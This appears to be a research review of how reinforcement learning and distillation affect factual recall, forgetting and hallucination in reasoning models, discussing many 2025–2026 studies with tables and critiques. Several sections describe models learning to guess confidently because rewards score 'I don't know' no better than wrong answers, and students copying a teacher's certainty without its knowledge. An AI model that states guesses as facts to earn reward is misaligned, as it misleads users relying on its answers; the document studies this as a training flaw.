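They divided PopQA questions by how often the subject and the answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. For Qwen3-8B, the training set had 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and the test set had 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The model had failed all three attempts at every question in both sets. Training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while test questions asked mostly for composers, parents and capitals.

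Qwen3-8B answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reinforcement learning on the rare facts, but only 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers to the same training questions. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%. None of the test answers had appeared in this training, so the models must have stored the facts earlier or guessed them.

The starting score is 0% because the researchers chose questions that the model had failed three times in a row. A model that gets a question right one time in five still has about an even chance of doing that (0.8³ = 0.51), so the model would probably have answered some of the questions correctly on a fourth attempt without any training. The low score after fine-tuning suggests that it wouldn't have answered many, but fine-tuning also taught the model to answer immediately, which may have lowered its score.

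Four more training objectives help separate these effects. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), the model samples several responses, a program keeps the correct ones, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them. GRPO also uses the incorrect ones, by making them less likely. The researchers varied how often they replaced the samples with new ones from the current model.

| Objective | Training text | New samples | Right answers (of 208) | Accuracy (%) |
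|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | reference answers | none | 2 | 0.96 |
| Static RFT | model's own right responses | never | 5 | 2.40 |
| Iterated RFT | model's own right responses | every batch | 20 | 9.62 |
| Offline GRPO | model's own right and wrong responses | never | 7 | 3.37 |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | model's own right and wrong responses | every pass through the data | 16 | 7.69 |
| Online GRPO | model's own right and wrong responses | every update | 21 | 10.1 |

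Fresh samples made the largest difference. Iterated RFT beat static RFT by 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 11.5. Learning from wrong responses seems to have added little, since online GRPO got only one more question right than iterated RFT. The difference between drawing new samples at every update and at every pass is also within the noise.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration with *on-policy* samples, which come from the current version of the model. When the model finds a better way to search its memory, that method appears in new samples and training can reinforce it. Training on old samples can reinforce only the methods that the original model tried.

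Training on new samples probably also helps simply because they contain more right answers as the model improves, even if it doesn't learn a better way to search. The original model rarely answered the training questions correctly, so a fixed set of its samples contains few right answers to learn from. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer about 15% of the time. If training raises the chance to 5%, that becomes 56%. Comparing runs with the same number of right responses would separate the two effects.

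Guessing could also earn the reward. A response earned the full reward of 1 if it contained any accepted answer, even if it listed several names. Twenty-five of the test questions asked for an occupation, religion, sport or country, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. The researchers did not report how often the model refused or answered falsely, so part of the gain could have come from a greater willingness to guess. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a guess rarely produces the right composer's name.

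It is also unclear which facts were rare in Qwen's training data. Zhang and colleagues took their counts from Dolma, a different dataset, and acknowledge that these counts are only a proxy.

The main limit on applying Zhang and colleagues' results to reasoning models is the difference in training. Zhang and colleagues started from instruct models and rewarded right answers to factual questions. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero started from base models and trained on mathematics, with programming as well for MiMo. In tests by Yao and colleagues, they lost 30 and 20 points on TriviaQA, respectively. Reinforcement learning can improve recall when the reward depends on recall, but that doesn't show what happens to recall when the reward depends on mathematics.

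### One base model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment much closer to that case. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and the other two with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. One of these two learned from solutions with reasoning traces, and the other from the model's ordinary responses.

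| Test | Base model | SFT on traces | SFT on ordinary responses | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, and fine-tuning lowered every score except the mathematics score. Huan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model lose general abilities and that reinforcement learning preserves them.

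The HaluEval scores alone can't support that conclusion. Guessing would score about 50%, so scores of 2% and 3% almost certainly mean that the fine-tuned models failed to answer in the required form. Even the base model scored below guessing, so the 5-point gain from reinforcement learning could also come from answering in the required form more often. The base model's 10% on CoQA may also reflect the form of its answers, because the answers to those questions are in the passage.

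Changes in the models' writing support the same conclusion. Huan and colleagues checked which tokens in a response the base model would have ranked differently. When they asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model's response had 14 such tokens and the fine-tuned model's had 158, including many uses of "wait" and "alternatively". A model that starts checking its reasoning in the middle of an email may also fail to give a one-word verdict, even if it has stored the facts it needs.

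The methods also differed in the size of their updates, with a learning rate 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. This difference is common, but it makes it harder to attribute the damage to the type of training alone.

Huan and colleagues also measured more than 20 released models. Four models trained with a method called SimpleRL scored higher than their base models on tests outside reasoning. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored slightly lower than its base model, and it was also one of the RL-only models that got worse on TriviaQA in a separate test. Scores outside reasoning can therefore rise or fall after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The study didn't include a closed-book recall test such as SimpleQA or TriviaQA. Adding one to the Qwen3-14B experiment would nearly settle how mathematics-only training affects that model's recall.

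### Forgetting as a rival explanation

If some reasoning models answer fewer factual questions correctly because training has erased the facts, better recall can't help. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. Several recent studies have compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by how much forgetting they cause.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained instruct models on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others, including mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss means that accuracy rose. For fine-tuning, they used correct responses from a larger Llama model.

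| Model | Training task | Gain on task: SFT, GRPO (points) | Loss elsewhere: SFT, GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 25.2, 18.4 | 27.8, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1, 14.6 | 38.5, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 60.4 | 36.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | following instructions | 24.2, 17.0 | 5.6, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4, 8.4 | 14.6, 0.2 |
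| Qwen2.5 7B | arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, but the model learned less of the new task. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, resampled before each pass through the data, prevented most of the forgetting. The same kind of frequent resampling produced most of the gain in recall that Zhang and colleagues reported.

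Chen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simulation that represents a model's old abilities and a new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. Fine-tuning has to put probability on every example response, including those the model would never write, and it can take that probability from the old peak. Reinforcement learning moves probability among responses that the model already gives. When the simulated model had two peaks, learning the new task through fine-tuning reduced the model's overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left that peak largely intact. When the model had only one peak, fine-tuning reduced the overlap slightly less than reinforcement learning did (0.64 against 0.70). The argument therefore assumes that real models resemble the two-peak case.

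Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a related explanation in *RL's Razor*. They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's responses on the new task from those of the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model, even though many others would solve the task. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

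It also failed in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, where Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They identified 297 *attention heads*, components that pass information between tokens, that the original model used for the task. The fine-tuned model still used about 52% of these heads. The reinforcement-learning model used about 68%, even though its responses had moved further from the original model's. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so it seems to have brought some of the original heads back into use. The researchers tested only one small model and left factual recall for later work.

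In all of these studies, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting could therefore explain the distilled models' losses in the comparison by Yao and colleagues. But if it were the main cause, the RL-only models should have lost less than the distilled ones, whereas two of them lost more on TriviaQA than any distilled model.

Yao and colleagues tested forgetting by measuring how far each model's weights had moved from its counterpart's. The table gives the average absolute change in weights, multiplied by 100, and the change in TriviaQA accuracy.

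| Recipe | Model | Change in weights | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-only training | DeepMath-Zero | 0.0040 | −20.1 |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B | 0.1590 | +1.7 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.3374 | −5.7 |
| Full pipeline | GLM-Z1-32B | 1.1529 | +2.7 |

Yao and colleagues note in their discussion that GLM-Z1-32B changed most and hallucinated relatively little, and they infer that the size of the change doesn't fully explain hallucination. In their conclusion, however, they write that the RL-only and distilled models changed less and that this "may explain their hallucination". The discussion is more convincing, because the paper doesn't explain why a smaller change would cause more errors, and four models from different families are too few to establish such a pattern.

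The measurements are also rough. The overall weight change reported for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is larger than the change in any of the three parts of the network listed in the table, so either the remaining weights changed far more or there is a mistake. A small change in important weights can also do more damage than a large change elsewhere.

DeepMath-Zero's weights moved only about one fortieth as far as Qwen3-14B's, yet it lost 20 points. Such a small change seems unlikely to have erased more than a third of the trivia answers that its starting model got right. It seems more likely to have affected how the model responds, especially since the model sometimes repeats itself until it runs out of space.

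DeepSeek's checkpoints provide better evidence that a model can score low despite having stored the facts. Reinforcement learning raised the SimpleQA score of Dev1, the checkpoint with only cold-start fine-tuning, by about 10 points. Most of that training used mathematics, code, logic and science problems, which could hardly have taught the model the names and dates needed for SimpleQA. Dev1 must therefore have already stored most of the facts behind the extra right answers. The reward also did not depend mainly on recalling trivia, unlike the reward in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But Dev1 had already been through cold-start fine-tuning, so the result doesn't settle what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a base model.

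Researchers could use Calderon and colleagues' method for measuring encoding to test whether MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost 30 points on TriviaQA because it forgot facts. They would give it and its base model the same article text, cut off before a name, and see whether each model could supply the name. If both did equally well, the loss would be a failure of recall or response format, which more training might reverse. If the trained model did much worse, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

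## What students learn from a larger model's reasoning

Distillation could make a model less factual by causing forgetting, or because the student lacks some of the teacher's knowledge. R1 is far larger than its students, so its traces probably contain facts that they never stored. According to the *knowledge-mismatch hypothesis*, a student trained on such traces learns to assert things it cannot recall.

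Suppose the teacher has learned who founded a band and states the name without hedging. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write the same name in the same place. A student that hasn't learned the fact can reduce its training loss by memorising the name or by learning to put a definite name in such sentences. Memorising the name helps with only one band, but the general pattern helps with every sentence of that kind, so the student also names founders for bands it has learned nothing about.

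The loss for the name has two parts:

loss = −ln P(some name) − ln P(right name, given some name)

Suppose the student has a 0.5 chance of naming someone instead of admitting it is unsure, and a name it gives has a 0.1 chance of being right. The loss is then 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If the student stops admitting uncertainty, its loss falls by 0.69 on every fact it doesn't know. It can reduce the other 2.30 only by learning each fact separately.

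Most of DeepSeek's distillation samples are about mathematics and code, where traces contain few obscure names or dates. If the hypothesis explains the distilled models' losses, then either the other samples caused most of those losses or the students learned to sound sure regardless of topic.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The hypothesis draws heavily on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted facts by how reliably a model could already recall them, then studied the effect of fine-tuning it on new ones. As the model learned new facts, it gave more wrong answers about facts it could recall before. It also struggled to learn the new facts, and fine-tuning mostly taught it to use the ones it already had. They tested only one model and did not mix in other kinds of task.

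Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three models. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it consistently got right and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on these other facts reached 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model memorised the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

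This decline is forgetting, which is not quite what the mismatch hypothesis predicts. Kaplan and colleagues considered three causes: a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, a shortage of storage, and interference between new facts and similar old ones. To tell these causes apart, they taught the model invented facts about things named with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a made-up city, Bergadena, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about things named with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that interference is a main cause of the forgetting.

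The experiment is strong evidence against a shortage of storage, but weaker evidence against the habit. A model could learn to answer every question about "Loc_fcfb42" and still treat questions about people and cities as before. The test also covered only facts the model had known, while the habit should cause the most harm on questions the model can't answer, where it gives a false name instead of admitting uncertainty.

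The effect may also be much smaller in ordinary training. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instruction examples, its accuracy on known facts ended only about 2.5 points lower. A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model prevented that loss. In the main experiment, the same penalty cut the 15-point decline to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

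### Training answers that fit the student's knowledge

Becker and colleagues tested the habit more directly by removing claims that the base model didn't know from its training answers. Their method, called Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. A language model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
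3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one.
4. The language model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

Qwen3-4B-Base's knowledge covered 79.4% of the claims. Compared with fine-tuning on the original answers, Recall Rewrite raised precision from 36.0% to 56.2% on biographies and from 76.6% to 84.2% on WildHalu. The model also refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. The biographies it wrote still contained about 10 supported claims each, but the number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to about 8. Some of that improvement must come from refusing to write about obscure people.

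A further experiment varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. Every version used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training answers (%) | Biographies refused | Precision, biographies (%) | WildHalu refused | Precision, WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 97 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 45 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 22 | 79.0 |

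All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first often refused to write biographies. Its training data had answers where the model knew the material and refusals where it didn't. In the other two datasets, the answers also contained claims the model didn't know, so a lack of knowledge no longer reliably led to a refusal. The mismatch hypothesis predicts roughly this result, and forgetting would not easily explain it.

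Surprisingly, training on only unknown claims did no more harm than training on half unknown claims. Perhaps half is enough to teach the model to state things it doesn't know. The answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, which complicates the comparison.

Becker and colleagues also tried training a model on its own answers, a seemingly simpler way to stay within its knowledge. Precision on biographies was 34.0%, slightly worse than with the original answers. The base model's answers contained false claims, and removing the claims that failed a check against Wikipedia raised precision to 42.3%.

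None of these experiments used long reasoning traces. Applying Recall Rewrite to R1's traces before distilling them into a small model would test the hypothesis much more directly, but nobody seems to have done it.

### "Wait" without a change of mind

Students can also copy the wording of a teacher's self-checks without really checking their own answers. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave to questions about medical codes. In 80% of them, the model wrote phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess, rejecting other options because they didn't match it. In the remaining 20%, it went back and forth between several options before choosing a wrong one. R1, the teacher, usually worked down through the levels of a code, for example from 81 to 81.3 to 81.36, while the student often stopped at the first digits or skipped this process.

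With only 40 answers, the true share of the first type could be from about 65% to 90%. Almost any wrong answer with a trace would also fit one of the two categories, since a model either keeps its first guess or doesn't. A model that never stored a code's meaning can't correct its answer by reconsidering it. Zhang and colleagues do not report the same analysis for correct answers or for a model trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the percentages whether distillation caused the problem.

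One of their examples is also doubtful. The model correctly decided that code 00.09 meant "other therapeutic ultrasound" and stuck to it. If its answer was wrong, the mistake was in matching the code to an option.

The accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the percentage of MedConceptsQA questions that four versions of Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly.

| Version | Answer only | Answer with explanation | Structured recall |
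|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Distilled | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Instruct | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

Each question has four options, so the base model's 22.1% is no better than guessing. The distilled model scored below the reasoning model with every prompt, and well below the instruct model when the prompt asked for an explanation. But on PopQA, the distilled model beat both the base and instruct versions with all three prompts (33.2% against 28.1% and 30.2% when asked for the answer alone). Ettinger and colleagues had found the distilled model slightly behind Qwen2.5-32B on the same test. The reasoning model led on PopQA too, so the evidence that distillation produces weaker recall than the reasoning model's training is more consistent than the evidence that distillation reduces a model's recall.

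Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found similar imitation in the length of traces. They correlated the time people took to solve reasoning problems with how much R1, its six students and the students' instruct counterparts wrote on them. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the instruct counterparts and 0.34 for the students. The students had copied the length of R1's traces but were worse than their counterparts at writing more on problems that people find hard. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, though none of the tasks tested factual recall.

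### Medical answers improve while the reasoning gets worse

The best evidence on factual accuracy in distilled traces comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote to medical exam questions. They took one trace for each of 1,273 test questions, split it into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and confidence.

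During distillation, the student's accuracy when voting among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and its calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.034. But the share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

The traces also got shorter, from 8.8 steps to 7.0 on average. Ignoring steps the judge was unsure about, false steps rose from about 2.7 to 3.5 per trace, while correct steps fell from 6.1 to 3.5. Much of the higher error rate therefore comes from the loss of correct steps.

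Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **The judge:** Every other judge and prompt they tried also found more errors after distillation, by 8 to 20 points.
- **The answer key:** When the judge could not see the correct answer, the error rate still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%.
- **Wrong final answers:** On 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.
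- **Writing style:** Rewriting the steps in a different tone left a gap of 18.6 points.

A clinical expert also checked 150 steps without knowing their source, and found errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before distillation, 40.7% of its steps after, and 2.4% of the teacher's. If about a third of the steps came from each source, chance could explain the difference between the student's two error rates. The expert's results therefore support the direction of the effect but add little evidence about its size.

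The answers could improve while the reasoning got worse because the student mostly learned to choose better among options it already considered. Distillation corrected the voted answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option had already been the student's second most common answer. Choosing one of four options also requires much less knowledge than explaining why the other three are wrong.

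They repeated the audit with other students and a weaker teacher. Accuracy in the next table comes from a vote in some rows and from single answers in others, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Student | Teacher | Accuracy (%) | Steps with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7 to 84.4 | 30.6 to 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 74.7 to 78.8 | 30.6 to 41.1 |
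| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.9 to 86.8 | 31.5 to 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8 to 84.2 | 22.8 to 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.8 to 73.6 | 31.2 to 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.6 to 67.6 | 56.5 to 49.1 |

Most of this fits the mismatch hypothesis. Errors increased less when the student was larger or the teacher weaker, and in both cases the gap between the teacher's knowledge and the student's was presumably smaller. The exception is Mistral-7B, the least accurate student, whose reasoning should have worsened most but instead improved. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it was so weak initially that it learned the task itself from the teacher's traces. That is plausible, but it means the size of the knowledge gap alone doesn't predict the harm.

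The audit did not test whether the student's errors came from a lack of knowledge. One could check this by turning each false step into a separate question and giving it to the student before distillation. A correct answer would rule out that explanation for the error. The traces were also about eight steps long, much shorter than R1's, so the same audit of an R1-Distill model might give a different result.

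### Learning from wrong traces

Developers usually keep only traces with a correct final answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that this filtering makes little difference. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong traces were 97.7% as accurate at mathematics as those trained on the correct ones. On science, coding and general-knowledge tests, the two groups' average scores differed by about a point.

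The models even improved on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of them before training, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. If it had mainly memorised the traces, training on wrong ones should have lowered its score. Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that students learn how to work through problems more than the content of the traces.

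Applied to facts, this conclusion means that a student may absorb few of its teacher's false statements, but also few of the true ones. It would then learn to write a trace with a fact at each step but have to supply the facts itself, which is roughly what the medical student did. Filtering traces by their final answer would not solve that problem.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a wrong solution can contain one slip among many valid steps, and a student can often work out the right step for itself, which it can't do with a fact like a date of birth. The teacher was also a 4-billion-parameter model that probably knew little the students didn't, so the experiment is weak evidence about a small student learning from R1. The general-knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, is also limited because it is multiple-choice.

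### Can overconfidence pass from teacher to student?

When a teacher model is sure of an answer, it is often right because it has stored the fact, so a student that copies its certainty without the fact will be wrong more often. The teacher may also be overconfident itself. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RLVR teaches models to guess, and that distillation passes this overconfidence on.

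Zhan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from an unusual setting. To protect models from copying, they trained teachers to be "undistillable" by rewarding them for differing from a small model. The teachers stayed accurate, but their students became much less accurate. On CSQA, a test of common sense, Gemma-3-4B fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. The researchers then read the students' answers to questions they had previously got right, and found that many were fluent but false.

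They describe a large gap between pass@16 and the accuracy of the most common answer as a consistent sign of this problem, but the gap was already large before distillation. For Gemma-3-4B on MMLU-Pro, it fell from 37 points to 26 after distillation. On the other knowledge tests, it grew by at most about a point. The gap therefore doesn't show that the students became more overconfident. A better test would distil the same model before and after its own RLVR and compare the two students' calibration.

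A student could also become overconfident even when its teacher is well calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher sees extra information with each question. A teacher that has seen helpful evidence can reasonably state 95% confidence, but the student learns to state the same figure without the evidence. A small student could become overconfident in the same way if its larger teacher's confidence rests on knowledge the student lacks.

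The direct evidence is mixed. Calibration got worse in both distilled models that Yao and colleagues reported results for, but it improved in Jiang and colleagues' medical student model, which was tested on multiple-choice questions like those it had trained on. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a student model doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's calibration, and that researchers have hardly tested this for small models acting as agents.

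### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, which the Qwen team used for its smaller models, trains the student on text it generates itself. Because the student is not trained to imitate sentences it would not generate, the training might push it less toward asserting facts it has not learned.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts to test what a student learns this way. They created 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. Because the entries follow no rule, a model can only memorise them. The student learned 20 of the tables and how to apply them one after another. One teacher had also learned the other five tables. Another had learned a new skill, working out separate branches of a calculation and then combining them.

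Across four models, students of the skilled teacher solved an average of 79.1% of problems with a structure they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students of a teacher with nothing new to teach. Students of the knowledgeable teacher answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables. In a separate test on real questions, on-policy distillation improved mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

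The 13.1% probably understates how much the students memorised, because each question required four correct lookups. If errors were independent, a student that knew 60% of the entries would score 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The best student, Gemma-2-2B, scored 33%, which corresponds to about 76% of the entries. The students therefore learned some facts, but not reliably enough for longer calculations, where accuracy was 0.5%.

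The main obstacle was the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The *forward* form weights each token by the teacher's probability p(x). On-policy distillation commonly uses the *reverse* form, which weights each token by the student's own probability q(x):

Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

Suppose there are two possible names, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient that raises the student's score for the right name is about 0.9 with forward KL divergence and 0.009 with reverse KL, so the student learns the name about a hundred times more slowly with reverse KL. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the student learned much more of the teacher's factual knowledge, whether the student or the teacher had written the training text.

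*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) also suggests that this training doesn't help by teaching students the answers. On-policy distillation from a suitable teacher worked even when the teacher failed every training problem, and it worked slightly better than when the teacher solved them all.

These results suggest that on-policy distillation is safer than imitating written traces, since a student that receives few new facts should suffer less interference from them. But the teacher's guidance can be poor on factual questions. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces that Qwen3-1.7B had written for the same question. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the training loss favoured the wrong trace on 36% to 39% of mathematics questions, 48% of MMLU-Pro questions and 60% of questions from SuperGPQA, a harder test of specialist knowledge. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the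 SuperGPQA figure was 66%. None of these studies counted false answers and refusals separately, so they do not show whether on-policy distillation reduces hallucination.

### Distilled students with reinforcement learning added

If distilled models hallucinate because they lack a final stage of reinforcement learning, adding one should help. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant training experiments, which found that the order of the stages matters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. When on-policy distillation came after RLVR, the student's accuracy fell from 38.5% to 28.4%, even as its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. A final stage of RLVR worked better after on-policy distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the student's accuracy before RLVR was similar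 in both cases. However, all of these scores come from six mathematics tests and one science test.

Two earlier results come closer to testing factual accuracy. RLVR raised the SimpleQA score of DeepSeek's Dev1, but Dev1 was as large as R1, so it had probably already learned more of the facts in its training traces than a small student would have. KnowRL reduced the false answers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but its reward scored factual answers and refusals directly, so the result doesn't show what RLVR on mathematics would do.

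Researchers could run a better test without training anything, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1, the version with reinforcement learning added, are both public. Testing the two models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA with the same settings, and counting refusals separately, would show whether reinforcement learning made this student more factual.

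## Training that rewards guessing over "I don't know"

Refusals should be counted separately because the usual reward in reinforcement learning never favours them. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 by answering and 0 by refusing.

Now suppose that "I don't know" pays b and that a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)λ from answering. This is more than b only when

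p > (b + λ) / (1 + λ)

Without a penalty, the condition is p > b. The table gives the threshold for several rewards, including two that Ren and colleagues used in KnowRL.

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Partial credit for refusing | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| Penalty of one point | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
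| KnowRL, refusals scored as wrong | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Penalty of nine points | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" when that response and wrong answers both score 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

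"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a deduction of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some guessing starts before this training. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Every method of training a reasoning model therefore starts from a base model that guesses at many facts, but this can't explain differences between the methods.

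In GRPO, an outcome-only reward discourages refusals. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The refusal gets the same advantage as the wrong answers, about −0.58, and becomes less likely. If none of the eight answers is right, all eight advantages are zero. Training on a question with this reward can therefore directly lower the refusal rate but never raise it. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the mean reward in the first example is −0.375 and the refusal gets an advantage of about +0.44.

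This assumes that the model sometimes refuses to answer during training. If it never samples "I don't know" on mathematics problems, the reward can't discourage that response, and any effect on factual questions has to come from a more general habit of answering.

### Mathematics problems without an answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on mathematics affects a model's refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but they gave that reply a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

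Refusals of unanswerable questions then fell in all four models on all three tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers describe reductions of more than 80%, but the absolute drops were much smaller because the models already answered most unanswerable questions, with average starting refusal rates of only about 0–20%.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In one case, a question about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became a question about subsets of "some positive integers". The model earned the reward on these problems only if it answered "I don't know". The table compares models trained without and with the unanswerable problems. For the first two tests, it shows the percentage of unanswerable questions the models refused,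 and for the last two, their accuracy on ordinary mathematics.

| Model | UMWP (word problems) | SelfAware (factual) | GSM8K | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 81 | 1, 94 | 90, 88 | 55, 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8, 85 | 9, 99 | 90, 85 | 57, 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0, 79 | 1, 70 | 83, 79 | 15, 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0, 4 | 16, 35 | 80, 80 | 57, 47 |

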